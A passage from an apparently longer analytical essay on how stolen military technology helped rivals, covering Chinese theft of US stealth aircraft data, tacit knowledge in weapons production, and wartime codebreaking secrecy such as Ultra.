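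If the inference is right, the warning probably helped the Soviets more than the machines did. The machines were useful only to a shipyard that already knew it needed better propellers, and they helped with only one source of noise. The warning would have given the Soviets a reason to work on every source, using methods that American officials had described in public. They could also act on it before they had any quiet submarines, by keeping their missile boats closer to home.

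## Stealth aircraft and the Chinese theft of their designs

The United States put its first stealth aircraft into service in 1983, and no other country had one until China's J-20 fighter entered service in 2017. Between those dates, Chinese hackers stole files on several American stealth aircraft, and a former engineer on the B-2 bomber went to China to help with a missile. American court records describe some of these thefts in detail but contain much less about what Chinese engineers did with the material.

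### How an aircraft hides from radar

A radar works like active sonar, but with radio pulses instead of sound. Engineers describe the strength of an aircraft's echo by its radar cross-section, written σ, which is roughly the size of the metal ball that would return the same echo. The signal weakens on the way out and again on the way back, so it falls with the fourth power of the distance. The range R at which a radar can just detect the aircraft therefore grows only with the fourth root of the cross-section:

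R ∝ σ^(1/4)

Halving an aircraft's radar cross-section shortens the range at which radar can detect it by only 16 percent. The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the stealth programme in 1974 and wanted to cut that range to a tenth, which required dividing the cross-section by 10,000.

The historian Westwick (2021) explains in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* that stealth aircraft reduce their radar echo mainly through their shape. Designers angle the surfaces and line up the edges so that most of the echo goes away from the radar. Coatings and other materials absorb part of what remains. Designers also have to control the aircraft's other signatures by cooling the exhaust, hiding the engines, carrying weapons inside the body and limiting radio and radar emissions.

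### Why the United States built one first

In Vietnam and in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Soviet-made air defences shot down so many American-made aircraft that American planners doubted their own aircraft would survive a war in Europe. The Soviet Union owned the best of these defences, so it presumably had less reason to look for ways to evade them.

The Americans also had most of the necessary science. Since the 1950s, the Air Force had paid for research on how objects scatter radar waves, much of it at the University of Michigan and Ohio State University. Aerospace firms had written computer programs that treated an aircraft as a collection of simple shapes and calculated its radar echo. NASA and the Air Force had supported work on computerised flight controls, which stealth aircraft need because their shapes often make them unstable.

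An important part of the theory behind stealth came from Moscow. Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at the Soviet Defence Ministry's main radar institute, had filled gaps in the existing theory of scattering, especially on the echo from edges. Once a designer has tilted an aircraft's large surfaces away from the radar, the edges produce much of the remaining echo. Ufimtsev published his theory openly in 1962, so the Soviet authorities presumably saw no military use for it. The US Air Force translated it in 1971 as part of a programme for reading Soviet technical literature. Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secret design shop, the Skunk Works, credited one of his engineers with spotting it. Westwick thinks the theory mattered most at Lockheed's competitor, Northrop.

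Ufimtsev later taught in California and, by Rich's account, said that senior Soviet designers had taken no interest in his theory. Lockheed nearly missed the opportunity too. Its aerodynamics specialists resisted letting radar experts decide the shape of an aircraft. Managers at the Skunk Works refused to pay for a key experiment, but a manager elsewhere in the company found the money.

### Which parts stayed secret

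The Soviets knew about the stealth programme by 1975, within a year of the first studies, because they read American trade magazines such as *Aviation Week*. The programme had started at the lowest level of secrecy, and the Pentagon did not move it to the highest until 1976.

After that, secrecy worked better. Lockheed's demonstrator, Have Blue, first flew in December 1977. In August 1980 the defence secretary, Harold Brown, confirmed that the stealth programme existed. The F-117, the attack aircraft that Lockheed developed from Have Blue, first flew in June 1981 and entered service in October 1983, but the government did not acknowledge it until November 1988. Even Britain learned of it only in late 1985. The government told the public that stealth was possible eight years before showing what a stealth aircraft looked like.

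The CIA did not entirely mind the leaks, because the press mixed facts with fantasy. Published estimates of the B-2's radar cross-section ran from 5 square metres to a millionth of a square metre. Detection range varies with the fourth root of cross-section, so a Soviet analyst who believed the first figure would have expected to detect the bomber from 47 times as far away as one who believed the second.

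Westwick estimates that secrecy added about 15 percent to the cost of the B-2. It also separated the design offices from the workers building the aircraft. But it kept auditors and most of Congress away, which he thinks helped Lockheed fly the F-117 only 31 months after getting the contract.

The F-117 flew over Baghdad on the first night of the 1991 Gulf War, and Iraq shot none down during the war. A Serbian crew shot one down on 27 March 1999 with a Soviet missile designed in the 1960s. In 2011 Davor Domazet-Lošo, Croatia's military chief at the time of the crash, said that Chinese agents had bought pieces of the wreck from farmers in the area. Nobody has confirmed this publicly. The pieces could have revealed what the coating was made of, but the aircraft was a 1970s design, and the ingredients alone would not have shown how to apply the coating.

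### How long the lead lasted

The length of the American lead depends heavily on which aircraft one compares.

| American aircraft | Chinese aircraft | Gap between first flights | Gap between entries into service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have Blue (flew 1977), F-117 (service 1983) | J-20 (flew 2011, service 2017) | 33 years | 34 years |
| YF-22 prototype (flew 1990), F-22 (service 2005) | J-20 | 20 years | 12 years |
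| X-35 prototype (flew 2000), F-35 (service 2015) | FC-31 prototype (flew 2012), J-35 (service 2025) | 12 years | 10 years |

Entry into service is the fairer measure because a prototype gives a state no military power. In the second row, however, it understates China's technical lag. The United States took 15 years to get from the YF-22 to a fighter in service, partly because the need was less urgent after the Cold War, while China took less than seven with the J-20. American engineers had shown that they could build such an aircraft two decades before Chinese engineers did.

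The F-117 was also a slow bomber without a radar, while the J-20 is a supersonic fighter, so the 12-year gap between the F-22 and the J-20 is a better measure of the American lead in fighters. For stealth aircraft of any kind, the United States led China by 34 years. Its lead was even longer over the Soviet Union, the rival it had built stealth to defeat. The Soviet Union never fielded a stealth aircraft, and Russia received its first production Su-57 fighter in December 2020.

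These figures are based on the assumption that the J-20 and J-35 are comparable to the American fighters, which outsiders cannot check. Western analysts have usually judged the J-20 less stealthy than the F-22, especially from the side and rear, but they work largely from photographs and computer models. The size of the J-20 fleet is less doubtful. By 2025 outside estimates put it at well over 200, more than the 187 F-22s that the US Air Force bought for its squadrons. In September 2025 China flew air force and naval versions of the J-35 in a parade of equipment that it described as in active service. It also released film that month of a J-35 taking off from its newest aircraft carrier, six years after the US Navy declared its own version of the F-35 ready for combat. A few J-35s in a parade are much weaker evidence of a working force than hundreds of J-20s, so the ten years in the third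 row may be too short.

### The F-35 files

Chinese hackers sought stealth data well before China had a stealth aircraft. CSIS lists a 2003 theft from a US Navy weapons station at China Lake that included data on stealth aircraft.

The best-known evidence about the theft of F-35 data is a set of slides from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked them, and the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published them on 17 January 2015. An online archive catalogues them as the NSA's *Chinese Exfiltrate Sensitive Military Technology* (2015) and dates them to 2011. The slides give a total of 50 terabytes for all the thefts, which also covered the B-2, the F-22 and a space-based laser. Writers sometimes attribute the whole total to the F-35, but the figure for that aircraft alone is "many terabytes", according to Silicon UK's *Leaked NSA Documents Detail Chinese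 Theft Of US Fighter Plans*.

The files included the F-35's radar design and detailed engine schematics, according to The Washington Times (2015). The same slides show more than 30,000 incidents on Pentagon networks, about 500 of them significant intrusions. China denied the theft.

The Pentagon's F-35 office replied that the slides described an incident from 2010 that was already public, and that the intruders had got only unclassified data, the Reuters reporter Andrea Shalal wrote that week. Both accounts can be right, because contractors keep much engineering detail in unclassified files, although American law forbids exporting it. But the F-35 office had an interest in playing down the loss, and nobody has published the files, so their value is still unknown.

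The date of the theft is uncertain. Nextgov's *Chinese Cyber Spies Stole Australian and U.S. Fighter Jet Secrets* (2015) places the main theft at Lockheed Martin in 2007, three years earlier than the F-35 office does. The Conversation's *Hacking the secrets of Australia's Joint Strike Fighter* argues that so much material was probably taken in several thefts over some years. It mentions 24,000 files that the Pentagon admitted losing from a contractor in March 2011, although nobody has shown that those files concerned the F-35.

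Other official evidence points the same way but adds little detail. IDGA's *Report Lists U.S. Weapons System Designs Hit by Chinese Cyber Spies* recounts that in 2013 the Defense Science Board listed the F-35 among weapons whose designs intruders had compromised, along with the Patriot and THAAD missile defence systems, the F/A-18 fighter and the V-22 transport. In 2017 Australia disclosed another theft of F-35 data. Fortune (2017) noted that Chinese hackers had often used one of the tools involved, but other hackers can use it too, and Australian officials did not name a culprit. No court has tested any of these claims about the F-35 intrusions.

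### Su Bin

A court did hear the case of Su Bin, a Chinese businessman living in Canada whose small company supplied aircraft cable equipment. He worked with two men in China from October 2008 until the spring of 2014. One of them broke into the networks of American companies and sent Su lists of the files he found. Su, who knew the industry, chose the ones worth stealing. In January 2010 he went through a 1,467-page list about the C-17, a large American military transport made by Boeing, and highlighted 146 files and folders.

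Canadian police arrested him in the summer of 2014. He later agreed to go to the United States, where he pleaded guilty in March 2016 to one count of conspiracy. That July a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Systems*. Prosecutors had asked for 57 months and his lawyers for 30. As part of the plea deal, the government dropped separate charges of stealing trade secrets and breaking arms export law.

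In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Su Bin*, Su admitted choosing the files, translating some of them, editing reports on their value and hoping to profit by selling the data. The agreed facts name the C-17 but describe the other aircraft only as American military aircraft and his partners only as Chinese citizens. Prosecutors identified the partners as officers in the Chinese military and said the reports went to the Second Department of its General Staff, which handled intelligence.

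Prosecutors identified the other two aircraft as the F-22 and the F-35 with the help of engineers who had written the stolen documents. The engineers' statements are in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016). The F-22 document was a training presentation of more than 140 pages about the device that pushes missiles out of the aircraft's internal bay. Its author thought a reader could use it to reverse-engineer much of the device. The F-35 document was a flight test plan, which set out how many aircraft to build for testing, how many hours to fly them and which parts to test. Lockheed Martin put almost 60,000 hours into the plan, equal to about 30 people working for a year. A Chinese team testing a different aircraft would still have had to do some of this work.

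The total number of stolen files is unclear:

| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 85,000 files on the C-17 | a claim by one of the hackers, cited by prosecutors |
| 630,000 files on the C-17, or 65 gigabytes | reported by The Register (2016) as the hackers' claim |
| 220 megabytes on the F-22 | reported in coverage of the same case |
| 32 American military projects | possible records of stolen data that Defense One's *US arrests Chinese aerospace exec in hacking conspiracy* (2014) described from the complaint |

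Kidwell, the historian of the US Air Force's investigation service, gives the figure of 630,000 files as fact in *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government*. But the hackers who reported it were writing to impress the people who paid them, and one report that Su edited asked for support to finish the job. So they had a reason to exaggerate, as Soviet managers had when they estimated the savings from stolen technology. Prosecutors based the government's loss on just seven C-17 manuals, which a US Air Force colonel valued at about $1.9 million. An expert for the defence, who had not seen the manuals, valued them at about $740,000.

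Su was even more optimistic in his emails. Defense News' *Chinese Businessman Pleads Guilty of Spying on F-35 and F-22* (2016) quotes him writing that the F-35 material would let China "catch up rapidly with U.S. levels" and stand on the giant's shoulders. The emails are good evidence of what he hoped to sell, but he may have exaggerated its value to make the sale.

### Noshir Gowadia

Noshir Gowadia, an insider, worked at Northrop from about 1968 to 1986 and contributed to the B-2's propulsion system and stealth features. He then worked on classified projects as a contractor until the government ended his security clearance in 1997. Between July 2003 and June 2005 he made six trips to China, where he designed and helped test an exhaust nozzle meant to make a cruise missile harder for heat-seeking weapons to find. China had paid him at least $110,000 by the time of his arrest in October 2005.

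In August 2010 a jury in Hawaii convicted him on 14 counts, and in January 2011 a judge sentenced him to 32 years in prison. His lawyers had argued that he gave China only unclassified information, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Former B-2 engineer gets 32 years for selling secrets to China* (2011) reported. The jury rejected this argument for two transmissions, a presentation on the nozzle and a computer file predicting how visible the missile would be. It acquitted him on three other charges of passing on information, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *AFOSI instrumental in B-2 spy conviction*.

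Gowadia's convictions involving China were about the missile. The jury also convicted him of revealing the range at which heat-seeking missiles could lock on to the B-2, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hawaii Man Sentenced to 32 Years in Prison for Providing Defense Information* describes the recipients only as people not authorised to have this information. The convictions do not show that China got the bomber's design, although people often remember Gowadia as the man who sold the B-2 to China.

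Gowadia may still have helped China more than his fee suggests. Su's partners sent files, while Gowadia sat with Chinese engineers, looked at their test results and corrected their design, which is a way of passing on tacit knowledge. His knowledge of the B-2 was old, since he had left Northrop 17 years before his first trip, but the principles of hiding a hot exhaust had not changed.

### What the theft was worth

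Many American officials and commentators think that theft saved China years of work and billions of dollars. Experts consulted by The Washington Post said that stolen designs sped up China's acquisition of advanced weapons, according to TheBlaze (2013), which also mentioned long-standing suspicions that F-35 data had helped China develop its own version faster. Kidwell writes that the C-17 files let China reverse-engineer many components. AIN (2016) reported that people credited Su's data with helping China develop the Y-20, a transport that resembles the C-17.

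As with the Soviet aircraft, the resemblance is the weakest part of this argument. The J-35 has two engines where the F-35 has one, and the J-20, with small wings near its nose, does not look much like either American fighter. Having the same job does not explain every likeness, since Lockheed and Northrop worked on the same problem in the 1970s and produced a faceted F-117 and a curved B-2. But a designer could have copied the F-35's outline from photographs, which had been public since 2000.

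Dates are better evidence of how the stolen files helped China. The Y-20 first flew in January 2013, about three years after the hackers sent Su the C-17 file lists. Engineers normally settle a large aircraft's basic layout much earlier than three years before its first flight, so the files probably helped with parts, manuals and testing rather than the overall design. The J-20 flew in January 2011, so the main F-35 theft could have influenced it if the theft took place in 2007, but came too late to shape it if the theft took place in 2010. The J-35 could have benefited in either case, since China was still developing it more than a decade later.

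Stolen files may be of limited use to a manufacturer, as the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli have argued about modern weapons in general. Kelly Johnson, who founded the Skunk Works, said that the Soviets could not have built his SR-71 spy plane even with the blueprints, because they could not cut, shape and weld the titanium. Stealth coatings are even harder to copy because many of them change with temperature, pressure and humidity. A Lockheed shop-floor manager compared them to living creatures. China also had to develop its own engines, and for years its J-20s flew with Russian ones.

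Combining the sensors' data may be harder still. The F-35's computers merge input from its radar, cameras and other sensors into one picture for the pilot. Lockheed Martin had every file on the aircraft, yet the Pentagon refused to accept new F-35s for a year from July 2023 because an upgrade to the computers and software was not ready. Stolen radar schematics would have helped a Chinese team understand the parts, but it would still have had to write and test its own software.

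The J-35 took about 13 years to go from its prototype's first flight to service, while the J-20, which had less to gain from the F-35 files, took under seven. This counts against the idea that F-35 data was a shortcut to a finished aircraft. The files may still have been useful, because the J-35's prototype began without a firm order from the Chinese military, and lack of money may explain the delay. A reasonable guess is that theft saved China a few years on particular components and tests, and less on the whole aircraft. Nobody has published enough about the Chinese programmes to calculate the time saved.

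Stolen designs are also useful to a state that never copies them. A Chinese air defence crew has a better chance against the F-35 if it knows how the aircraft's radar works or in which directions the aircraft reflects radar most strongly. China could use the designs this way without being able to make the coatings or engines, so the theft may have hurt the United States sooner than any Chinese fighter did.

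The US Air Force said in 2020 that it had flown a demonstrator of its next fighter, and in March 2025 it chose Boeing to build the aircraft, the F-47. On 26 December 2024 people in China photographed two new tailless combat aircraft in flight. The American lead in this generation is therefore about four years, measured by first known flights, although neither country has such an aircraft in service. China may have stolen secrets about the American aircraft too, but its designers had no public photographs of it to imitate.

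## Why a stolen design is often not enough

Chinese engineers had stolen files on American stealth aircraft, but they still had to build their own. Building from stolen files takes people who can understand them, accurate machine tools, the right metals and chemicals, suppliers for thousands of parts, somewhere to test the result, and time to fix what goes wrong. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists what nuclear weapons require, and spies can supply almost none of it. The list, which he calls incomplete, includes enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, test sites, and institutions that can run a large construction project.

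Some of what a state needs besides the design takes years to acquire, however much it spends. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli 2019) cites an estimate that shipbuilding workers need six to eight years to reach 90 percent of their peak productivity. A state that stole a complete submarine design but had no experienced shipyard would need about that long just to train its workforce.

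### What the drawings leave out

Even a state with good factories lacks the tacit knowledge of the people who made the original. The sociologist Harry Collins studied this in a case that involved no spies. His 1974 paper, *The TEA Set*, describes how scientists learned to build a new kind of gas laser invented by a laboratory in Quebec. He reported in a 1985 book that nobody succeeded by using only written sources or by learning from a middleman who had not built one.

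The articles left out the length of one wire. The laser needed a heavy capacitor, which stores electric charge and releases it suddenly. Collins explained in Physics Today's *Q&A* that someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode would then be too long, and its inductance, which resists sudden changes in current, would keep the laser from working. Visitors to a working laboratory saw the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

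Collins could explain this in a few sentences, so a spy could have passed it on too. But a scientist whose laser works may not think to mention the wire, and a thief would not know to ask about it. Personal contact gets around this problem because the learner can see details that nobody thinks to mention. Western laboratories had similar trouble repeating a Russian measurement on sapphire crystals, and succeeded only after scientists from Glasgow and Moscow visited each other. A thief can rarely arrange such visits, though Noshir Gowadia's trips to China had much the same effect.

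MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, drawing on the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections. They concluded that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and a state that wanted them again would partly have to reinvent them.

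The history of the bomb only partly supports this. About twenty British scientists worked at Los Alamos and knew much that was not in any document. Yet Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and did not test one until October 1952, taking longer than the Soviet Union had taken after Hiroshima. The scientists' experience evidently could not make up for Britain's smaller industrial effort.

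The Livermore weapons laboratory in California tested the question more directly in the 1960s. It asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to produce a credible bomb design using only unclassified information, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. They finished in 1967, and the laboratory concluded that their bomb would probably have worked. This counts against the idea that bomb design depends heavily on tacit knowledge, but the experiment is not evidence about manufacturing because the physicists never had to make anything.

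### Fogbank

The United States later had trouble reproducing one of its own nuclear weapon materials. In the 1980s the government made a classified material, code-named Fogbank, for the W76 submarine warhead, and then stopped. When it set out to refurbish the warheads about twenty years later, engineers at the Energy Department's plant in Oak Ridge could not make Fogbank again. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that few records of the process existed and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

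In March 2007 the engineers had a tentative method, but the material had problems in its final tests. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*, they needed another year and an additional $69 million to find a method that worked. The agency in charge called the affair an example of "lost knowledge".

Others blamed the agency. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) found that it had not adequately addressed one of the programme's highest risks. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, saw this as evidence of terrible management, not missing expertise. In the Los Angeles Times article *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*, the agency's spokesman said the department had not lost its crucial skills.

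A 2009 Los Alamos laboratory account, linked in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, traced the failures to a missing impurity. The original process had depended on an impurity in the raw material, but the workers had not known this, and the modern plant cleaned it out. If so, the retired staff could not have explained the problem. A foreign spy with every document from the 1980s would probably have failed in the same way, unless his raw material happened to contain the same impurity.

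### The argument that copying has become harder

Gilli and Gilli argue that growing complexity has removed most of the advantage latecomers had in weapons around 1900, when they could copy what worked and skip the leader's mistakes. Scholars of international relations have generally assumed that latecomers have this advantage. By Gilli and Gilli's count, a combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on about 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 runs on 5.6 million.

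Any two parts of a machine may interfere with each other, and a machine with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or about 125,000 for 500 parts and 45 billion for 300,000. Most pairs in an aircraft never come near each other, but engineers still have to find the pairs that cause trouble, and the drawings don't record every fault the engineers found and fixed.

An imitator therefore needs a far larger industrial and scientific base to use a stolen design than it once did, and Gilli and Gilli add that civilian factories no longer provide that base. During the First World War, the car maker Rolls-Royce was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the business. Today military production needs tools and tests that no car maker has. Knowledge is also spread over more people, so a single defector can bring only a small part of it. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, while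 more than 6,000 worked on the F-35.

Gilli and Gilli compare two cases. The battleship Dreadnought, which Britain commissioned in 1906, made all earlier battleships obsolete. Germany matched it within three to five years, although the German navy had ignored intelligence about the ship and held back its own research on turbines. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, German shells hit their targets about as often as British ones, at 2.3 percent against 2.45 percent. China had far more help in trying to match the F-22, including stolen files and Russian aircraft to take apart. Yet twenty years after China began work on the J-20, Gilli and Gilli still judged it inferior to the F-22.

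This comparison measures the American lead but does not show how much time theft saved. By their own account, China's experience of producing fighters in the late 1990s was limited to Soviet designs of the 1950s and 1960s. China then took about twenty years to get a stealth fighter into service, as long as the United States had taken with the F-22. China probably had help, since it started with so little experience and still matched the pace of the most experienced industry in the world.

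Their cost figures are weak too. They put the J-20 at $100 million to $120 million and the F-22 at $143 million, and conclude that China saved 14 to 20 percent, but those prices imply a saving of 16 to 30 percent. The price of one aircraft is also a poor guide to what theft is worth, because stolen files mostly save research and testing.

Robert Farley, a professor who writes on military affairs, made the strongest published reply in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). He argued that the Dreadnought combined existing technologies in a new way, while stealth needed fresh research. Japan and the United States had thought of a battleship with only big guns before Britain did, but built theirs more slowly. Farley considers precision-guided weapons a better modern parallel, and China seems to have mastered those better than stealth. If he is right, the Dreadnought and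 stealth differ in the kind of weapon as well as the century, so comparing them can't show that copying in general has become harder. He also noted that the spread of missiles, and even nuclear weapons, has depended mainly on whether governments chose to build them.

Gilli and Gilli answered in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that stealth had spread remarkably slowly even though its principles were published in 1962. They added that being second-best in the contest between stealth and detection may be worth little, since a few loose fasteners can expose an aircraft. This is a good defence of their claim about stealth, but it does not refute Farley's point about simpler weapons.

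Copying may also help engineers create their own designs later. The Strategist's *Rising dragon, slumbering Sam* argues that copies and upgrades gave a generation of Chinese engineers valuable experience. Yang Wei, who designed the J-20, had worked on two earlier fighters. Comparing one copy with its original would miss this benefit.

### China's fighter engines

Fighter engines are a good test of Gilli and Gilli's argument because China had nearly everything it needed to build them except experience. It had access to Rolls-Royce engines in the 1970s, later bought complete Russian engines, and had technical documents for the Russian AL-31. It also spent about $22 billion on developing fighter engines between 2010 and 2015.

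The hardest parts of a jet engine to make are the turbine blades, which spin in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals, and at such temperatures it stretches and cracks along the boundaries between them. The best blades are therefore single crystals, with cooling air flowing through them. Cutting one open and measuring it does not show a competitor how to grow thousands without flaws. According to Air Power Asia's *Why China Pulled Ahead of India in Fighter Jet Engine Race* (2026), early Chinese batches often failed because of impurities and internal cracks.

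China formally approved the WS-10, its first modern fighter engine, in 1987 and certified the design in 2005. Early engines reportedly needed an overhaul after about 30 hours of flight, compared with 400 for the Russian engine. Air Power Asia writes that the WS-10 was reliable enough for mass production by the early 2010s but still rather unreliable in 2017. Experts at an American conference in 2022 said that up to 40 percent of Chinese fighters might still depend on Russia for engines or parts, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

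Work on the WS-15, the engine intended for the J-20, began around the late 1990s. An engine exploded in a ground test in 2015, and in 2018 an anonymous source said engineers had still not found the main cause of its problems. The J-20 meanwhile entered service with Russian engines and then moved to an improved WS-10. In March 2023 a Chinese official said the WS-15 was ready for mass production (Kadidal and Narayanan, *Chinese WS-15 engine prepared for mass production*). A J-20 flew with two of them that June (The Diplomat, *China's J-20 Gets Another Upgrade*, 2023). In January 2026 the manufacturer released pictures of what looked like a production aircraft with the engine.

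The WS-15 may be more powerful than the F-22's engine. 19FortyFive's *The J-20 Stealth Fighter Spent Years Flying On Borrowed Engines* gives unofficial estimates of 160 to 180 kilonewtons of thrust for the WS-15, against just over 156 for the F-22's engine. But according to the article, nobody outside China knows how long the WS-15 lasts in service, and durability was the WS-10's weakness.

The F-22 entered service in 2005, so the American lead in this class of engine was about twenty years. China was slow even with foreign engines to take apart, as Gilli and Gilli would have expected. But it seems to have overcome within eight years the difficulties that looked insoluble in 2018. Gilli and Gilli did say that China was not destined to fail, only that it could not catch up cheaply and quickly. Their article is a better guide to how long copying takes than to how long American superiority will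 last. *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, found that Chinese air power posed a fundamentally different level of threat in 2025 than in 2020.

### Two copies that worked

In 1944 several American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union, which was not yet at war with Japan, interned the crews and kept three aircraft that could still fly. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the bomber. His engineers took one apart and measured every piece. They had to recalculate the thickness of many parts because Soviet sheet metal was made in millimetres rather than fractions of an inch. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, just under two years after the order.

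The Soviet aircraft industry already knew how to build large metal bombers when it copied the B-29 as the Tu-4. Instead of copying the B-29's engine, it used its own, developed from an American engine it had made under licence since the 1930s. The Tu-4 was a little heavier than the B-29 but still useful. It entered service around 1949, about five years after the B-29 first saw combat, when jet fighters were already making both aircraft obsolete.

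Pakistan had much less industry to work with. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands from 1972 to 1975 for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriched uranium with gas centrifuges. These fast-spinning cylinders separate the lighter uranium needed for a bomb. Khan helped translate secret documents on a newer German model and went home with designs, knowing which firms made the parts.

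The list of suppliers was probably as useful to Pakistan as the designs. European companies sold it parts it could not make itself, because export controls at the time were much looser on components than on complete machines. Pakistan first enriched uranium in 1978 and had weapons-grade material by the mid-1980s.

Other buyers got less out of similar designs. Iran obtained drawings and parts from Khan's suppliers in 1987 but first announced in April 2006 that it had enriched uranium to the level used in power reactors. War and a diplomatic freeze explain some of the delay. Libya bought centrifuges and bomb drawings from Khan's network, yet had only a few small test installations when it gave up its programme in December 2003.

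R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear policy scholar, doubts that theft matters much for centrifuges. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argued from the history of centrifuge programmes that small teams with ordinary engineering skills had repeatedly built simple machines good enough for a weapons programme. He concluded that many states could do the same without stolen designs or foreign parts, and that export controls would not stop them. On this view, Khan's theft saved Pakistan some time, but Pakistan could have built centrifuges without it. Kemp's argument is weakest for countries with few trained engineers, because many of the early programmes were in industrial countries such as West Germany and the Netherlands, and Libya failed even with help.

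### When copying is fast

| Copy | What the copier had | Own industry at the start | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Tu-4 bomber | three complete aircraft | strong | 2 years to first flight |
| German battleships | news of the British design | strong | 3 to 5 years |
| Pakistani centrifuges | designs and names of suppliers | weak, but it could buy parts | over 2 years to first enrichment, about 10 to weapons-grade material |
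| Iranian centrifuges | drawings and some parts | weak | 19 years to reactor-grade uranium |
| Chinese WS-10 engine | Russian engines and documents | partial | 18 years from approval to certification |

These cases suggest that copying is fast when the country copying a design already has the necessary industry and the design tolerates imprecision, and slow otherwise. The Tu-4 met both conditions. China lacked the industry to copy engines, and a tiny flaw in a blade can destroy an engine. Testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2014 similarly attributed improvements in Chinese weapons in general to a combination of better factories and foreign technology. Five cases are a small sample, though, and knowing that an industry succeeded makes it easier to call it strong.

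A thief can sometimes buy the industrial capacity it lacks, as Pakistan did, so whether a stolen design is enough depends partly on what other countries are willing to sell. It also depends on how much imprecision the thief can tolerate for its purpose. An electricity company would reject a centrifuge that breaks down often and wastes material, but a government that wants enough uranium for a few bombs may accept it.

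Sometimes one person has enough tacit knowledge to make up for missing documents. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer captured by the Soviets in 1945, helped develop their centrifuge. After his release in 1956, he rebuilt a version of it at the University of Virginia, largely from memory. Gilli and Gilli's claim that a defector can bring only a fraction of the knowledge is convincing for a fighter that 6,000 engineers worked on, but one engineer could know enough to rebuild a simple centrifuge.

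Fogbank is an exception of the opposite kind, because the United States had the industry and was copying its own product, yet the work still took years. A rival that copies slowly can also catch up by other means. Trimble, in *The Weekly Debrief*, notes that since 2015 China has fielded a missile that outranges the best American air-to-air missile and beaten the United States to a manoeuvring hypersonic weapon, which it could not have done by copying finished American weapons. The rule also applies only when the thief has to manufacture something, which is not true of a stolen file such as an AI model's weights.

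## Secrets that lasted, and what they had in common

In all the cases so far, a rival obtained at least part of the secret. Other secrets were kept better, and the best documented of them concern making and breaking codes. For 29 years after the Second World War, British officials hid the fact that they had read Germany's most secret messages. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, hid a new kind of encryption for 24 years, and IBM and the NSA hid a way of attacking ciphers for about 16. Reading the German messages helped the Allies through most of the war, but Britain gained almost nothing from the encryption method.

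### Ultra

Germany enciphered much of its military radio traffic on Enigma machines, and its senior commanders used a teleprinter cipher that the British called Tunny. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park, a country estate north-west of London, read a great deal of both. The Allies called the resulting intelligence Ultra. British Heritage's *Top-Secret ULTRA* (2000) puts the staff at 12,000, and a CIA reviewer put the number of British decryption devices at almost two hundred by 1944.

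The Allies risked exposing Ultra whenever they acted on it. German commanders noticed things going wrong but found other explanations. When the British sank the battleship Bismarck, the Germans blamed loose talk and secret agents. When convoys steered around U-boats, the Germans credited British radar, according to Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security*, a review of a book by the historian R. A. Ratcliff. Ratcliff found that German experts repeatedly investigated their ciphers and certified them as secure every time.

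In 1943 a spy in the US Navy Department told the Germans that the Allies were reading U-boat messages. *Der Fall Wicher*, a study that the NSA has since released, describes the crisis that followed. The Germans changed the Enigma machine and the rules for using it, and by 1944 they were acting as if the Allies could read its messages. But they blamed a traitor or stolen keys, so they kept using Enigma and only banned sending top secret information on it. They never doubted Tunny, another German cipher machine whose messages the Allies were reading. The Allies therefore kept much of their advantage for two years after the leak.

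The Soviet Union learned about Ultra during the war. John Cairncross, a British civil servant who spied for Moscow, translated decrypted messages at Bletchley Park in 1942 and 1943 and smuggled some out. Churchill was already sending Stalin warnings based on Ultra, with the source disguised, but Cairncross's material was more detailed, and Stalin trusted stolen information more. Station HYPO's *The Imitation Game and the Real John Cairncross* (2026), a reprinted NSA article, concludes that his material most likely helped the Soviet army prepare for the German offensive at Kursk in 1943. A letter in The New York Review of Books disputed the stronger claim that it decided the battle.

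The formula in the American classification handbook gives a staff of 12,000 about a 12 percent chance of including a spy. Bletchley Park had at least one, but he worked for the Soviet Union, which was also fighting Germany and had no reason to tell it the secret. The British seem not to have noticed him at the time. He lost his job because of papers that investigators found after two other Soviet spies fled in 1951. He confessed to MI5 in 1964, but a KGB defector named him publicly only in 1990, according to the Society of Antiquaries of Scotland.

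### Hiding Ultra after the war

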